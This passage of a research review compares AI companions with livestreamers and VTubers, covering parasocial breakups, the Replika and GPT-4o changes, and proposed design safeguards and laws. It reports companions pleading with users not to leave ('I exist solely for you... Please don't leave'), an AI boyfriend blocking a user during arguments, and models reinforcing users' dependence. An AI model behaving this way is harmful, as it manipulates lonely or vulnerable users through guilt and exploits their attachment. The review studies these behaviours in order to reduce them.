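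De Freitas thinks this could explain some displacement. People may see less of their friends because they are giving an AI the care they would otherwise give those friends. Researchers usually suppose instead that the AI has satisfied people's need for company, or that friends are harder work. De Freitas suspects that adolescents are especially vulnerable, along with older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after.

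The theory predicts that if researchers strengthen people's attachment to a companion, for example through repeated conversations or mutual confiding, the companion's pleas will be more effective at getting them to stay. It also predicts that feelings of responsibility and guilt help explain why companion users see less of other people, even after accounting for how much comfort they seek from the AI.

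The farewell experiments tested neither prediction. Jessie's plea, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", kept people for less time than the other manipulative replies did, and guilt explained none of its effect. These results support the theory poorly but don't refute it, since people who have known a chatbot for 15 minutes have little reason to feel responsible for it. The comparison of short and long conversations doesn't help, because the only manipulative reply it used was the hint at something more. A fair test of the first prediction would randomly assign people to talk to a companion for a month or for a day, and have it answer their goodbye with either a plea or a neutral message.

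To test whether feeling responsible for a companion reduces users' contact with other people, researchers would have to ask users whether they feel responsible for it and record whom they see. If feeling responsible made no difference to contact after accounting for attachment, De Freitas's explanation of displacement would be wrong, even if the companion's pleas did delay users' goodbyes.

### What limits a streamer who pleads

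Some streamers evoke caregiving in their fans, though celebrities do not in De Freitas's comparison of attachment figures. October's group competed for gifts, and she often left the stage without any. Siyue, one of her few paying fans, knew that October would probably get nothing if Siyue stayed away. She once slipped out of her office and spent 5,000 yuan in under half an hour to help October keep her place in a new group. Song told Tan that rescuing a streamer can make fans feel like saviours, and that this feeling comes to matter more than the money.

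*“豪掷千金”的违规打赏，为何屡禁不止？* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists playing on viewers' pity among the ways streamers induce gifts.

Fatigue limits how many people a streamer can work on. Hu Lili, another dancer in Tan's article, gets up at nine to message her highest-ranking fans, often performs until late, and then thanks everyone who sent a gift. She doesn't dare rest, and spends much of her income on presents for fans. But a team can get around this limit. *中國直播抖內無下限風波 監管重拳能否扭轉亂象？* (Chang [張], 2026) describes a 66-person fraud ring in which colleagues wrote some of the affectionate private messages that viewers thought came from the streamer.

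Being in public also limits how hard a streamer can press for gifts, because viewers who see the begging may object or leave. This offers little protection once the contact becomes private. Xinhua reports that a retired person who added a streamer on the messaging app WeChat went from sending gifts to transferring tens of thousands of yuan at a time. The family sued, and a court ordered the streamer to return 144,000 yuan. In another case, a court found that a streamer had deliberately induced gifts and that the platform had failed in its duty to supervise, and ordered the platform to repay 7.875 million yuan.

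A companion app has neither limit. It doesn't get tired, and it can send private pleas to every user at once. Its maker has a reputation to protect, but the experiments suggest that this discourages only the cruder pleas.

The need a streamer expresses may also be real. October could dance all day and earn a few dozen yuan, and when Siyue sent a gift, part of the money reached her. Streamers with an agency usually keep about 40%, according to Xinhua. If Ines's companion told her it was lonely and she paid for another month, all of the money would go to companies, and nobody could say whether the companion had been lonely.

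## What happens when the streamer leaves or the AI is changed

A user who pays for an AI companion every month can still lose it overnight, because the company can alter it or close the service. Streamers also quit, and television series end. Researchers call the end of a bond with a media figure a parasocial breakup, and most of the evidence on it comes from television.

### Parasocial breakups on television

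In *Parasocial breakups*, Cohen (2003) developed a questionnaire about how viewers expect to react to losing a favourite figure and gave it to three samples. Teenagers expected to be more upset than adults did. Women had stronger bonds than men but did not expect to suffer more. Cohen later surveyed 381 Israeli adults for *Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters* and found that both viewers with stronger bonds and those who were anxiously attached expected to react worse.

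These were forecasts, which may be wrong. The American television writers' strike of 2007–08 let Lather and Moyer-Gusé study a real, though temporary, loss. They surveyed 403 students while the strike kept their favourite programmes off the air. Ohio State University's *Television 'Breakups' Cause Some Viewers Distress, Lead to More Media Use* (2011) reports that students with stronger bonds were more distressed, and that those who watched mainly for companionship were the most distressed. Women again had stronger bonds than men but were no more distressed. Moyer-Gusé considered the distress much milder than that of a real breakup, but thought it might be worse for older people who rely on television for company.

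During the strike, half the students watched more reruns and about 40% spent more time online, but only 18% saw more of their friends and family. Losing a media figure evidently doesn't lead most people to spend more time with others, so a company that withdraws an AI companion can't assume that its users will turn to their friends instead.

*When good friends say goodbye* surveyed 279 students after the last episode of the sitcom *Friends*. The strength of a student's bond with their favourite character was the best predictor of distress, but lonelier students were also more distressed. Fans of the Australian soap *Neighbours* reported a greater loss than the *Friends* viewers, according to The Conversation. These fans were unusually committed, and some had followed the characters for decades.

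Viewers' separation from a character can be permanent, as after a finale, or temporary, as during a strike. *Farewell on screen* (Möri, 2024) adds the uncertain breakup, in which viewers don't know whether they will see a character again. Users of AI companions often face this uncertainty, because a company can undo a change weeks after making it.

### VTuber graduations

VTuber agencies borrowed the custom of "graduation" from Japanese pop groups. The agency announces the VTuber's departure in advance, the performer leaves on good terms, and fans normally get a farewell stream, sometimes with a concert. In a "termination", the agency ends the contract at once, usually without a farewell.

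*Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl* (Lee, Wang and Lu, 2025) compared one ending of each kind at the agency hololive. Kiryu Coco graduated in July 2021 after about three weeks' notice, and around half a million people watched the final stream. The agency terminated Uruha Rushia's contract in February 2022 with immediate effect, citing a breach, and Rushia's videos disappeared from public view. The researchers coded the emotions in 13,655 Reddit posts and comments from nearly three years. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that an emotion was less common in posts about Coco than in posts about Rushia.

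| Emotion | Odds ratio, Coco against Rushia | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the performer | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Disapproval | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Confusion | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 |
| Shock | 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Sadness | 1.36 | 1.22 to 1.52 |
| Love | 3.16 | 2.71 to 3.71 |
| Respect | 9.01 | 7.53 to 10.87 |

Lee and colleagues write that fans were less sad about Coco than about Rushia, but the odds ratio they report for sadness implies the opposite. If the ratio is right, notice and a farewell spared fans much of the shock and anger but did not make them less sad. Sadness did fade faster after Coco's graduation. The coefficients imply that the odds of a post expressing sadness halved about every ten weeks for Coco and about every eight months for Rushia.

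Two cases can't isolate the effect of a farewell. Fans had other reasons to worry about Rushia's performer, who had shown signs of stress before the termination. Coco had helped build the English-speaking fan community on Reddit, which may explain some of the love and respect.

Fans coped in many of the ways people do after a death. They drew pictures, rewatched old streams and told each other how they had first found the VTuber. Some rushed to copy Rushia's videos before they were removed, and a few stayed in Coco's chat after the final stream ended. Having been through earlier graduations did not seem to help much.

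The performer often returns as a new character, which fans call a reincarnation. Rushia's fans were less worried once they saw that her performer was well. But some fans gradually stopped watching the new characters, even when the personality seemed the same, because the performers no longer appeared with their old colleagues.

### Replika and GPT-4o

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. The companions still worked, but they now answered advances with "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let users who had joined before February restore the old version.

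De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks around the change. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points, but hardly changed in the same weeks of 2022.

Angry posts may reflect disappointment at losing a paid feature rather than mourning, so De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion, a pet and several favourite products had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, users expected to mourn their companion (64) less than a pet (75), but more than a brand (47) or any of the other products. They did not expect to be more disappointed by losing their companion than by losing a favourite app. The participants came from Replika's official forums, and about half called their companion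 a partner, so casual users would probably mourn less. The survey didn't ask about losing friends or relatives, so it isn't evidence that people would mourn a companion as they would a person.

The later journal article, *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), also covers OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to De Freitas's summary, both this change and Replika's provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and poorer mental health, and more often said that the companion's personality had gone completely. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back. One likely reason for the difference between the groups is that many people use ChatGPT only as a tool. Another is that a companion that suddenly refuses intimacy seems to be rejecting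 its user, which a change of tone need not imply.

After the outcry, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users, as Futurism's *404 Boyfriends* describes. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February. The Guardian reports that users had two weeks to prepare. They could recreate their companions' memories and quirks on other companies' models, but said nothing compared with GPT-4o.

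*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) offers a theory of why a copy can disappoint. People may recognise a particular AI by its voice or appearance, its usual behaviour, and its history with them, and some of these matter more than others. If Ines moved her companion to another model, it could still know about the driving test but respond differently to her nerves. The theory is mainly about robots and has not been tested directly, but it fits what happens with VTubers. After a graduation, the performer carries on without the character, while a transferred companion is the same character with, in effect, a new performer. In both cases, some people feel they have not got back what they lost.

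### Thirty changes to AI companions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or withdrew a companion. In 11 of them, users lost a whole service, a model or a character. Safety or regulation was a reason in half of the cases. Companies gave users adequate advance information in only ten cases and practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in only eight.

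The researchers then studied 19 of these events using seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for general trends. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, although the uncertainty interval for suicidal thoughts included no change.

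Reactions were worse after some changes than others. When users lost something that sustained the relationship, such as a model or romantic roleplay, the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 46% more than after other changes. When companies offered no practical help, the odds of expressing loneliness rose by about 49% more. Poor notice made no clear difference at first, but language about depression worsened slightly over the following days.

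This does not show that notice is useless, because Do and colleagues had few events to compare and counted notice only as adequate or inadequate. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which users, especially more attached ones, felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended. The figures also do not show that individual users became suicidal. People in distress may have been more likely to post, and software that looks for suicidal language could misread posts about a companion's "death".

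### How the endings differ

| Ending | Notice | Reason given | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco's graduation, 2021 | About three weeks | Amicable departure, which some fans doubted | The performer and the videos |
| Rushia's termination, 2022 | None | Breach of contract | The performer, but not the public videos |
| Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, 2023 | None | Unclear to many users | The companion, with the old version back after seven weeks for existing users |
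| Closure of the companion app Soulmate, 2023 | About a week | Changes at the company | Whatever users could rebuild elsewhere |
| First removal of GPT-4o, 2025 | Little or none | Launch of GPT-5 | GPT-5, and soon GPT-4o again for paying users |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, 2025 | About a month | Safety, after a user's suicide and legal pressure | The platform, without open-ended chat |

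Human performers can leave more abruptly than AI companions, as Rushia's fans had less warning than Soulmate's users. The clearer difference is that Coco's fans all lost the same character and could recall the same jokes, while Soulmate users each lost a companion that no other user had known, even though they held digital funerals together. Outsiders can be unkind in both cases. Futurism describes people on X mocking a woman's farewell letter to an AI boyfriend, and visitors to the Coco threads asked why everyone was acting as if they were at a funeral, though Coco's fans greatly outnumbered these visitors.

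Another difference is whether people know the relationship is over. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint as a potentially harmful feature of these relationships. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read roughly 800 Reddit posts about endings and found that users who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair their companion. One kept feeding old conversations and letters into the system, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. Users who considered the loss final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

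GPT-4o's return in August 2025 may therefore have comforted its users and given some of them a reason to keep hoping. But the most attached users may be the least willing to accept that a loss is final, and users who move on may stop posting about it.

### What grief can and cannot show

People grieve when they lose a bond that mattered to them, in good relationships as well as bad ones. Someone can cry for weeks after their dog dies without having relied on the dog too much. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Baker and Cohen in which the grief people imagined feeling depended on how close they felt to the other party, not on whether the relationship was one-sided. Grief for a streamer or an AI companion is therefore mainly evidence of closeness, and closeness alone is a poor guide to problematic use.

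Distress after the loss can still reflect a person's circumstances. Lonelier *Friends* viewers suffered more, as did students who watched television for company, perhaps because they had fewer other people to turn to. They may have needed more company after the loss even if their viewing had done them no harm.

A lack of grief proves just as little, because someone who loses every night to role-play may feel nothing when their app closes and switch to another the same day.

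Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who had role-played as a prince protected by a female knight. He deleted the app because he was spending more and more time in that world and thinking about it constantly, and then felt empty and broken. The growing hours and constant thoughts suggest his use was becoming a problem. His sadness afterwards adds little to that evidence, and his ability to leave suggests he still had some control.

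What people do in the months after a loss is more informative than what they post in the first fortnight. If an update changed Ines's companion, she might cry for a week and then have lunch with her sister, or she might spend her nights trying to rebuild it and be late for work again. Her posts in the first fortnight could look the same either way, and Do and colleagues measured only that period.

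For the same reason, the distress of the teenagers who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI doesn't show whether the ban was right. The ban did hurt them, but they would have been distressed whether the chats had been helping or harming them.

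## Which design measures follow and how well they are supported

A ban like Character.AI's takes open-ended chat away from every teenager, including those who can control their use. Most other proposals keep the companion and change what it writes, how long people can use it or how much they can spend. Streamers have long experience with such limits, because some viewers want more than a streamer can give.

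### How streamers set limits with viewers

Tynan and Linehan (2024) interviewed seven models in Ireland who sell erotic pictures and videos on the subscription site OnlyFans. Subscribers also pay for personal attention. Some mistook it for mutual attraction, looked for the models' private accounts or asked to meet. Several models tried to refuse politely without losing the fan. "I'm trying not to annoy them because I need them to watch," one said. Models were firmer with fans who deliberately pushed their limits, and muted or blocked some of them. Tynan and Linehan did not interview fans, so the study can't show how these refusals affected them.

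Duncanson (2023) interviewed 32 women and non-binary Twitch streamers for the doctoral thesis *It's not numbers, and it's not just usernames*. The streamers set rules for the chat and appoint moderators to enforce them. One warns rude viewers before banning them, and so far has not had to ban anybody. Many withhold personal details such as their surname or city. Another streamer, Ashewyn, talked openly about her depression, and viewers then unloaded their own troubles on her until she was emotionally burnt out. She now makes clearer what she is willing to hear.

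An AI companion could copy the polite refusal, the clear rules and the restraint about personal stories. If Ines asked her companion whether it had missed her, it could say that it doesn't wait for her between conversations, and then ask how her day went. The case of the AI boyfriend that blocked a user during arguments suggests that companions shouldn't copy blocking.

Streamers set limits largely to protect their own privacy, safety and energy. An AI companion has no known need for such protection, so its limits would have to serve the user. Like the OnlyFans model, the companion's maker depends on the people it would have to refuse.

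### Less relationship-seeking behaviour

Ashewyn's experience suggests that personal stories encourage confessions. A less relationship-seeking companion would not invent such stories, claim to be lonely or declare its love. In the four-week steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, colder chatbots caused less separation distress than warm ones, and users of the colder chatbots were no worse off in emotional health or loneliness.

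New users may not much miss a companion's claims about its relationship with them. In *CompanionSim* (2026), American participants rated simulated chatbots as less likable and less humanlike when they made such claims. The claims also lowered both affective trust (the sense that the chatbot cares) and cognitive trust (confidence in its competence). Women and older participants liked chatbots with companionship behaviours slightly less than other chatbots, while men and younger participants showed no significant difference. But the participants were judging unfamiliar chatbots, and someone whose companion has said "I love you" every night for a year may well miss it.

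The main drawback is that people may feel less understood, as they did with the colder chatbots in the steering trial. In *CompanionSim*, invalidating the user also lowered likability and trust. Designers could try removing the companion's claims of love and loneliness while keeping its close attention to what the user writes. Kirk and colleagues changed all these behaviours together, so their trial didn't test this combination.

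Companies can check for relationship-seeking behaviour before they release a model. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had one language model play four users, including Ray, a recently widowed retiree who starts with small talk. In each conversation, the simulated user gradually treated the chatbot as more human, became more attached to it, depended on it more, did all three, or did none of these. The researchers ran each combination of user and behaviour five times on each of eight models from four companies, for a total of 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges. The model that had played the users and a second model scored every reply on seven signals, such as whether the chatbot accepted being a substitute for human relationships.

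When the simulated user did all three, six of the eight models reinforced the behaviour significantly more than in ordinary conversations. Models from the same company differed much less than models from different companies, which suggests that training choices matter more than a model's size. The two judges agreed on how the eight models ranked, but reached different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, including seven where they disagreed about whether reinforcement had gone up or down. A company could therefore use such a test to compare its model with others, but not to measure precisely how much a change had helped. The test also can't show how the replies would affect a real widower.

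### Neutral farewells

A stream ends for all viewers at once, and the streamer usually says goodnight without asking any one of them to stay. A companion could similarly answer a goodbye with a goodbye, without pleading, asking a question or hinting that it has more to say. The audit and experiments by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp suggest that this is feasible and lets people leave promptly.

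Nobody has tested whether months of neutral farewells help people keep control of their use. Neutral farewells probably do users very little harm, because anyone who wants to keep talking still can. If a goodbye suggests suicidal intent, the app should respond with a safety check instead.

### Reminders that the companion is an AI

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an early version of the Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues, recommends making it explicit that a chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. The idea is that people become attached because they forget they are talking to a chatbot. But fans of the AI streamer Neuro-sama described it as both a technical project and a friend, which counts against this explanation.

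In an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do nothing or cause harm. Studies repeatedly find, they say, that people become attached to chatbots even though they know they aren't human. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, and confiding increases closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the bond. It could also hurt isolated people by reminding them that the only source of support they feel they have is not a person. In the most extreme case, the researchers fear, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They cite a young person whose final message expressed a wish to do so.

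This argument rests on related research that did not test reminders. The ratings in *CompanionSim* offer some direct evidence. Chatbots that said they were AI were rated lower on likability and cognitive trust, but the study does not report a drop in affective trust. Reminders might therefore make people more careful about a companion's advice without weakening the bond, which would still help someone about to follow its advice on medication.

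The effect of reminding users that a companion isn't human probably also depends on the rest of the design. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) describes Woebot, a mental health chatbot that frequently reminded users it wasn't human and discouraged them from becoming too attached. These reminders fitted how Woebot behaved the rest of the time. If an AI boyfriend declares his love and the app then displays a banner saying he is software, the company is sending the user contradictory messages.

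Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. A trial could randomly assign regular users to get a reminder at the start of each conversation, every hour, or not at all, and measure both distress and attachment. Until there are results, it seems sensible to put reminders at the start of conversations and leave them out when the user is upset.

### Breaks and time limits

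A streamer's schedule gives viewers a predictable time to stop. Ines could set her own by telling the app that she wants to finish at midnight. Shortly before twelve it would stop raising new subjects, and at midnight it would say goodnight. She could override the limit, but at the end of the week the app would show her how often she had. Overriding it five nights out of seven would be better evidence of how well she controls her use than her total hours.

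No study has randomly assigned companion users to a daily limit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* provides the closest evidence on ordinary use. Its 183 participants either chatted with Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. According to De Freitas's summary, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. A strict daily limit for everyone would therefore restrict many people whose use does them no measurable harm. But the trial can't show whether a limit would help someone who already stays up messaging a companion until three in the morning.

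Research on other products shows how limits can go wrong. *Can't Stop* (2026) compared sudden pop-ups with interventions that gradually make it harder to scroll through short videos. It measured how quickly people stopped, which the researchers warn favours pop-ups because people notice them sooner. This measure also doesn't show whether people stay away. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), people did short writing tasks using chatbots with built-in obstacles. The obstacles stayed the same whatever the person was trying to do, which sometimes caused frustration, and the researchers suggest letting users adjust them.

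A limit would be hardest on people who have nobody else to talk to at night. An app could, for example, still allow them a brief conversation after midnight and refer them to a helpline if they are in distress.

### Prompts towards human contact and shared use

Viewers who chat on Twitch tend to have more ties with other viewers, and viewers with more of these ties report slightly higher well-being. An AI companion can't be such a tie, but it can encourage its user to form or keep ties with other people. For example, it could ask a user whether she has told her sister about her driving test and help her work out what to say. The experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science suggests that preparing this way can lead to the real conversation, but it did not cover months of companion use.

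*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows both the promise and the risk of such prompts. A user confided in a chatbot called Lexa about her family. She followed its advice to talk to others about her problems and said this helped her improve as a person. But when it encouraged her to see a therapist, she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A prompt can evidently hurt if it recommends help that the user can't get. The companion could first ask whom she trusts and what she has already tried.

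Shared use would go further by putting several users in a conversation with the same companion, so that they could get to know each other and notice when someone was struggling. This is untested and would have a considerable drawback, because many people use a companion to say things they would not say in front of others.

Groups also need moderators. Twitch moderators are usually volunteers, and Duncanson found that streamers have to choose them carefully. One streamer gave the job to a friend, who then temporarily silenced other friends for fun. In a group of people discussing their loneliness, a moderator like that could do serious harm. Optional groups for hobbies or language practice would be a safer place to start.

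### Spending limits and notice of changes

Viewers can buy influence over a streamer as well as attention. One streamer Duncanson interviewed offered to stream in costume once viewers bought a certain number of subscriptions. A single viewer then bought so many that she was in costume for every stream, and she came to see this as a form of control. An AI companion does not feel controlled in this way, so nothing on its side discourages a user from spending more.

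An app could ask new users to set a monthly maximum and delay any increase by a day, so that they couldn't raise it in the middle of an argument or a romantic scene. It could also avoid charging by the message or minute. These ideas come from cases of fans who got into debt, and no study has tested them on companion users. Someone who can easily afford more would lose little by waiting a day. Spending limits would not help people on a flat subscription who lose sleep using the app.

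Research on both streaming and AI supports giving users notice of major changes. Kiryu Coco's fans, who had notice and a farewell, expressed less shock than Uruha Rushia's. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a warning reduced the sense of loss when an AI interaction ended. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) adds that putting a companion's affectionate behaviour behind a paywall can cause profound distress, so notice should cover changes in price as well as in the model.

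A good notice would state the date of the change, whether it is permanent and how to save old conversations. The notice would do users little harm, although some may spend the remaining weeks dreading the end. A company that discovers its companion is encouraging self-harm should still change it immediately and explain afterwards.

### Detecting overreliance in conversations

An app that could detect which users were losing control could intervene only with them. Nguyen and colleagues define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They used 44 earlier publications to derive 14 indicators that a reader could recognise in a user's messages, including treating the AI as a genuine companion, sharing one's private life, letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified, claiming that only the AI can meet one's needs, and returning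 compulsively. They also list 35 kinds of harm linked to the relationship.

The researchers applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. At least one indicator appeared in 72 conversations (63%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Harm appeared in 12 conversations. An app that intervened at the first indicator would therefore have interrupted at least 60 conversations in which the researchers found no harm.

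Many of the indicators describe closeness more than loss of control. Sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion made up 62% of all instances, and both are ordinary parts of emotional reliance. The link between overreliance and harm is also partly circular, because emotional dependence on the AI counts as an indicator of overreliance and dependency counts as a harm.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the indicators. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of real cases found:

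F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For 12 of the 14 indicators, at least one detector had an F1 of 0.70 or more. No detector found any instances of the other two, compulsive return and feeling no need to talk to others, which are the indicators closest to loss of control and displacement. There was only one instance of compulsive return and five of feeling no need to talk to others, so the researchers had very few cases to test on.

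Even the successful detectors could raise many false alarms in practice. The test sets contained one real case for every four other messages, but such cases are far rarer in actual conversations. The best detector of emotional dependence had an F1 of 0.78. If its precision and recall were both 0.78, then for every 100 real cases and 400 other messages it would raise 78 correct alarms and 22 false ones, a false alarm rate of 5.5%. In the full set, 178 of 12,726 messages showed emotional dependence. At those rates, the detector would find about 139 of them and raise about 690 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

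That is probably too pessimistic. Half of the other messages in each test set were deliberately difficult because they showed a different indicator. If all the false alarms came from those messages, the detector would raise only about 117 false alarms in the full set, and just over half of all its alarms would be correct. The true figure is probably between these two estimates. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on recurring patterns rather than isolated messages, and matching the response to the pattern.

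Rath and colleagues proposed something similar in 2025 in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*. As Singh and colleagues describe it, a second model flags parasocial cues in what users write. A separate model has the advantage of not playing the companion's role. But a parasocial cue is mainly a sign of a bond, and people with strong bonds often use companions without problems. An app could better detect loss of control by combining the text with times of use, missed limits and a direct question to the user.

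It is also unclear what should follow an alarm. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying court documents and simulated conversations to find the right moment to intervene. According to Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, the team may eventually design alerts for users or changes to the chatbot's replies. An alert would have to be gentle, because a false one would tell users that a relationship they value is unhealthy. Users may also confide less once they know a second system is checking their messages for signs of a problem.

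### Protections for minors and what the law requires

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and applies to users of all ages. Operators must tell people that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to give users they know to be minors the same reminder every three hours and to suggest a break. Operators must notify adults only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Both laws also require a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

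Three hours is a long gap between reminders, since even the heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged under 28 minutes a day. Someone who talked to a companion from midnight to 2:45 a.m. every night could be late for work every morning without ever getting the second reminder.

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give all users the protections meant for minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the bills signed that day include limits on chatbot sessions. The new laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

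China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion, and advance notice before a service closed. It also barred companions from obstructing users who want to leave, which would rule out most of the manipulative farewells in the audit.

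Lawmakers have good reasons to start with minors, but minors are also the group with the least evidence. Singh and colleagues considered simulating a minor but decided against it, and all the users in the overreliance study were adults. The best evidence from research on human performers is the survey of Spanish minors, in which parents' explanations were associated with less problematic use and bans with more. An app for teenagers could therefore help families talk, for example by letting a teenager share a weekly summary that shows when they used the app but not what they wrote.

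Age restrictions have drawbacks for adults too. An app that checks ages has to collect identity documents or estimate age from other data, which may put off people who want their use of a companion to stay private. An app that doesn't check would have to give a 60-year-old widower the protections designed for a 14-year-old. Teenagers who use a companion to talk about something they can't tell their parents would lose more than adults, especially if they then turned to an app with no protections.

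### How well each measure is supported

None of the tests in the table assessed whether people regained control of their use, so "tested on AI" means only that researchers have observed some effect of the design measure on people using AI.

| Measure | Status | Main evidence | Likely cost to users who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking behaviour | Tested on AI | Four-week randomised trial | Feeling less understood |
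| Neutral farewells | Tested on AI | Experiments lasting minutes | Very low, with an exception for suicidal users |
| Reminders that the system is an AI | Untested on regular users | Ratings of simulated chatbots | Possibly high for isolated people |
| Breaks and time limits | Inferred from streaming | Streamers' schedules | Loss of company at night |
| Prompts towards human contact | Tested on AI | One experiment on difficult conversations | Hurtful if help is out of reach |
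| Shared or group use | Inferred from streaming | One-off surveys of Twitch viewers | Loss of privacy |
| Spending limits | Inferred from streaming | Individual cases of overspending | Low if users set the limit |
| Notice before major changes | Tested on AI | One experiment, and two VTuber departures | Low, apart from dread of the ending |
| Action after detecting overreliance | Untested | Tests of the detectors only | False alarms and less privacy |
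| Protections for minors | Untested | One survey about influencers | Loss of support, and age checks for adults |
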